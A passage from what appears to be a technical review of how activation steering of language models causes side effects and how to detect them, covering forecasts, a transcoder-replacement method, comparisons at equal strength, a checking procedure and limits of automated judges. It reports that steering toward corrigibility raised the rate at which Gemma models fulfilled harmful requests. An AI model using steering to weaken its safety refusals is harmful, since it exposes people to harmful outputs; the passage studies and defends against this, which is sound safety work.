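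$$r_U^\top v_T = 1, \qquad r_T^\top v_U = -1.$$

Each vector still raises its own behavior by 1, and the cosine between the two vectors is zero.

The forecast of Ong and colleagues uses the same product of a readout and a steering vector, with a map for the layers in between:

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i.$$

They trained a linear probe $r_j$ for each behavior at a layer after the steering layer, and a linear map $W$ that predicts the later layer's hidden state from the steering layer's. They fit both on only 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered texts per model, compared with about 128,000 steered texts for the full matrix.

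For behaviors that the probes could detect reliably, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects of a new steering vector. For the effects of different vectors on a new behavior, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.37. Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to about 0.8 to 0.9, so the forecasts leave most of the ranking unexplained.

The forecast did better at predicting whether a behavior would increase or decrease. Among the tenth of effects with the largest predictions, it was right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. But plain cosine similarity reached 66–75% on its own top tenth, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better overall and covers behaviors that have no working steering vector.

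The size of an effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured. Some behaviors respond to almost any steering, and a behavior's average response to other vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. When there isn't time to test every behavior, it makes sense to start with the ones that respond most easily and use the forecast to add others. A prediction of no effect isn't a reason to skip a test, because the top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest effects.

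### Training a layer to protect a behavior

If a check finds a harmful side effect, one can change the steering vector or the model. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced supervised transcoder replacement, which changes the model by replacing the MLP at the steering layer with a transcoder. Steering then acts on 256 of the transcoder's sparse features.

Training has to account for steering, so it uses a temporary steering vector $u$ and adjusts it together with the transcoder. The rest of the model stays frozen. The loss has three terms:

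$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}(\alpha u) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{protect}}(\alpha u) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}(0).$$

The first rewards the target behavior under steering. The second penalizes any change that the same steering causes in next-token probabilities on prompts for the protected behavior. The third keeps the model close to the original when steering is off. After training, Yu and colleagues froze the transcoder, discarded $u$, and fitted ordinary steering vectors on the new features.

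The target was corrigibility, and the protected behavior was the refusal of harmful requests. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, on three datasets that played no part in training. These are the results, in percent, for a steering vector trained only on the target:

| Model | Version | Corrigibility: off | steered | Attack success: off | steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
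| Gemma-3-4B | Original | 77.1 | 79.7 | 11.4 | 42.5 |
| | Replacement | 78.5 | 79.6 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 76.7 | 74.1 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| | Replacement | 79.3 | 84.7 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original | 73.2 | 82.0 | 10.9 | 35.0 |
| | Replacement | 78.2 | 84.1 | 11.1 | 12.9 |

The replacement removed most of the safety damage in both Gemma models. Mean-difference vectors also became much safer in all three models. A method with its own protection term did better on Gemma, but its small reduction in attack success on Llama could be due to chance.

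However, the replacement had some of its corrigibility even with steering off, because its training also rewarded corrigibility. On Gemma-3-12B, turning steering on raised corrigibility by 5.9 points in the replacement and 8.9 in the original. On Gemma-3-4B, the gains were 1.1 and 2.6 points. Weaker steering could therefore account for some of the improvement in safety, though probably not all of it. If side effects grew in proportion to the target effect, a 5.9-point gain in the original Gemma-3-12B would raise attack success by about 16 points, compared with the 1.8-point rise in the replacement.

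The results on the target were also mixed, which the average does not show. In Gemma-3-4B, the steered replacement scored higher than the unsteered original on accepting changes that would make it less helpful, honest and harmless, but lower on the other three groups of corrigibility questions. The experiments cover only one target and one protected behavior, so they would not have detected any change in moral judgment or sycophancy, for example.

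### Comparing methods at equal effect

Yu and colleagues steered both versions at the same nominal strength, which doesn't guarantee the same target effect. Many of the comparisons between steering methods have a similar problem, because each method runs at the strength that its own tuning selected. An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking:

| Setting | Target gain | Harm |
|---|---|---|
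| Method A, strength 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Method A, strength 2 | 20 | 8 |
| Method B, default strength | 10 | 3 |

Method A does less harm than method B when both produce a gain of 10 points, but someone who tests A only at strength 2 will conclude that B is safer.

Dividing the gain by the harm doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio can change with steering strength. Method A's ratio is 5 at strength 1 and 2.5 at strength 2, while B's is 3.3, so A ranks above B only at strength 1. Weak edits can also have high ratios. In *SteeringSafety*, one method had a ratio above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although no successful bias intervention closed as much as 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

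Subtraction has a different flaw, because it can give the same score to a method with side effects and one without. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a net steering effect as the share of texts that emphasize the target value more than before, minus the share that emphasize other values more. A share of 50% means no change. A method with shares of 80% and 60% has the same net effect as one with 70% and 50%, but only the first has side effects.

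It is better to measure each method at several strengths and compare side effects where the target effects match. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plotted side effects against target effects for 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. No method that steers hidden states made the model express the target concept more strongly than a written prompt did without causing larger combined side effects. Any comparison should therefore include a prompt.

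### A checking procedure

1. Decide on the target effect in advance, such as 10 more warm answers per 100, and measure it in the kind of text the model will produce for users.
2. Find the lowest strength at which each method reaches that effect on validation prompts. If a method can't reach it without ruining the text, report that and leave the method out of the comparison.
3. Fix the layer, vector and strength. Then confirm on new prompts that the methods still have about the same target effect.
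4. Test the unsteered and steered models on the same prompts for general ability, safety and unrelated behaviors. Include prompts unlike those used for fitting, such as other languages, since Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that side effects tended to grow there.
5. Repeat the tests with a random vector of the same length, and with a vector fitted to shuffled labels. Damage that also appears with these comes from disturbing the model in general.
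6. Report every change with its sign and a confidence interval. List harms separately, starting with the largest, so that a gain on one behavior can't offset a loss on another.

The third step matters because a setting can look safe by chance. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose steering strengths for seven behaviors in four models under a limit on lost accuracy, then tested them on new data. A setting passed only if it still moved its target and the lower confidence bound on each of three ability tests stayed within the limit. The share of settings that passed was 37.5% with a limit of one percentage point, 72.7% with three points, and 76.8% with five.

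A steering setting can fail a one-point limit on accuracy loss without doing real damage. Suppose steering changes 4% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse. The net change is zero, but the 95% interval extends about one point either way, so the setting may fail. A strict limit therefore requires a large test to narrow the interval.

### What judges and lists can miss

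Language models do much of the scoring in these checks, and two models can agree and both be wrong. In the study by Ong and colleagues, scores from a second judge, from another model family, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the main judge's. One of the researchers also rated texts for 15 behaviors without seeing the main judge's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's scores met the study's threshold of 0.70 on only four behaviors and was as low as 0.30. It was nearly perfect for empathy and detecting harmful intent, so the judge may be good enough for only some behaviors.

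*SteeringSafety* found the largest harms in social behaviors, but the judge that scored them agreed least with people. Its agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.92 for harmful compliance and 0.86 for factual answers. The 12.9 points for social behaviors are therefore a good sign that something got worse, but not a precise measurement. The benchmark also cuts written answers off after 64 tokens, so it can't detect problems that appear later.

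Automatic scoring without a judge also has problems. Siu and colleagues first searched the text of each answer for one of the two allowed options, but 67% of steered Llama's answers to the political questions contained neither. They switched to comparing the probabilities of the two options, which measures the model's preference but doesn't show whether it failed to answer. Both measures are worth reporting.

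Testing a list of behaviors chosen in advance can only reveal changes in those behaviors. In Raj's experiments, settings that passed all three protected tests could still damage other abilities, which he measured with mathematics problems and ordinary text prediction. The choice of prompts matters as much as the list, since a drop in refusals can't show up on prompts that would never be refused anyway.

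General measures of disturbance can help detect changes in the unlisted behaviors. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) estimates how far an edit shifts hidden states in directions other than the target. In Qwen2.5-14B, larger estimated shifts were associated with lower accuracy over six benchmarks, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. Such a measure can indicate that an edit is disruptive, but it can't identify which behavior changed. An edit with a small overall shift might still weaken one important safeguard.

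Human readers may also notice changes that the judge was not instructed to look for, such as vaguer advice from a model steered to be warmer. They can be shown pairs of steered and unsteered answers in random order, without being told the target, and asked what differs. Any difference they notice repeatedly can then be tested separately on new prompts.
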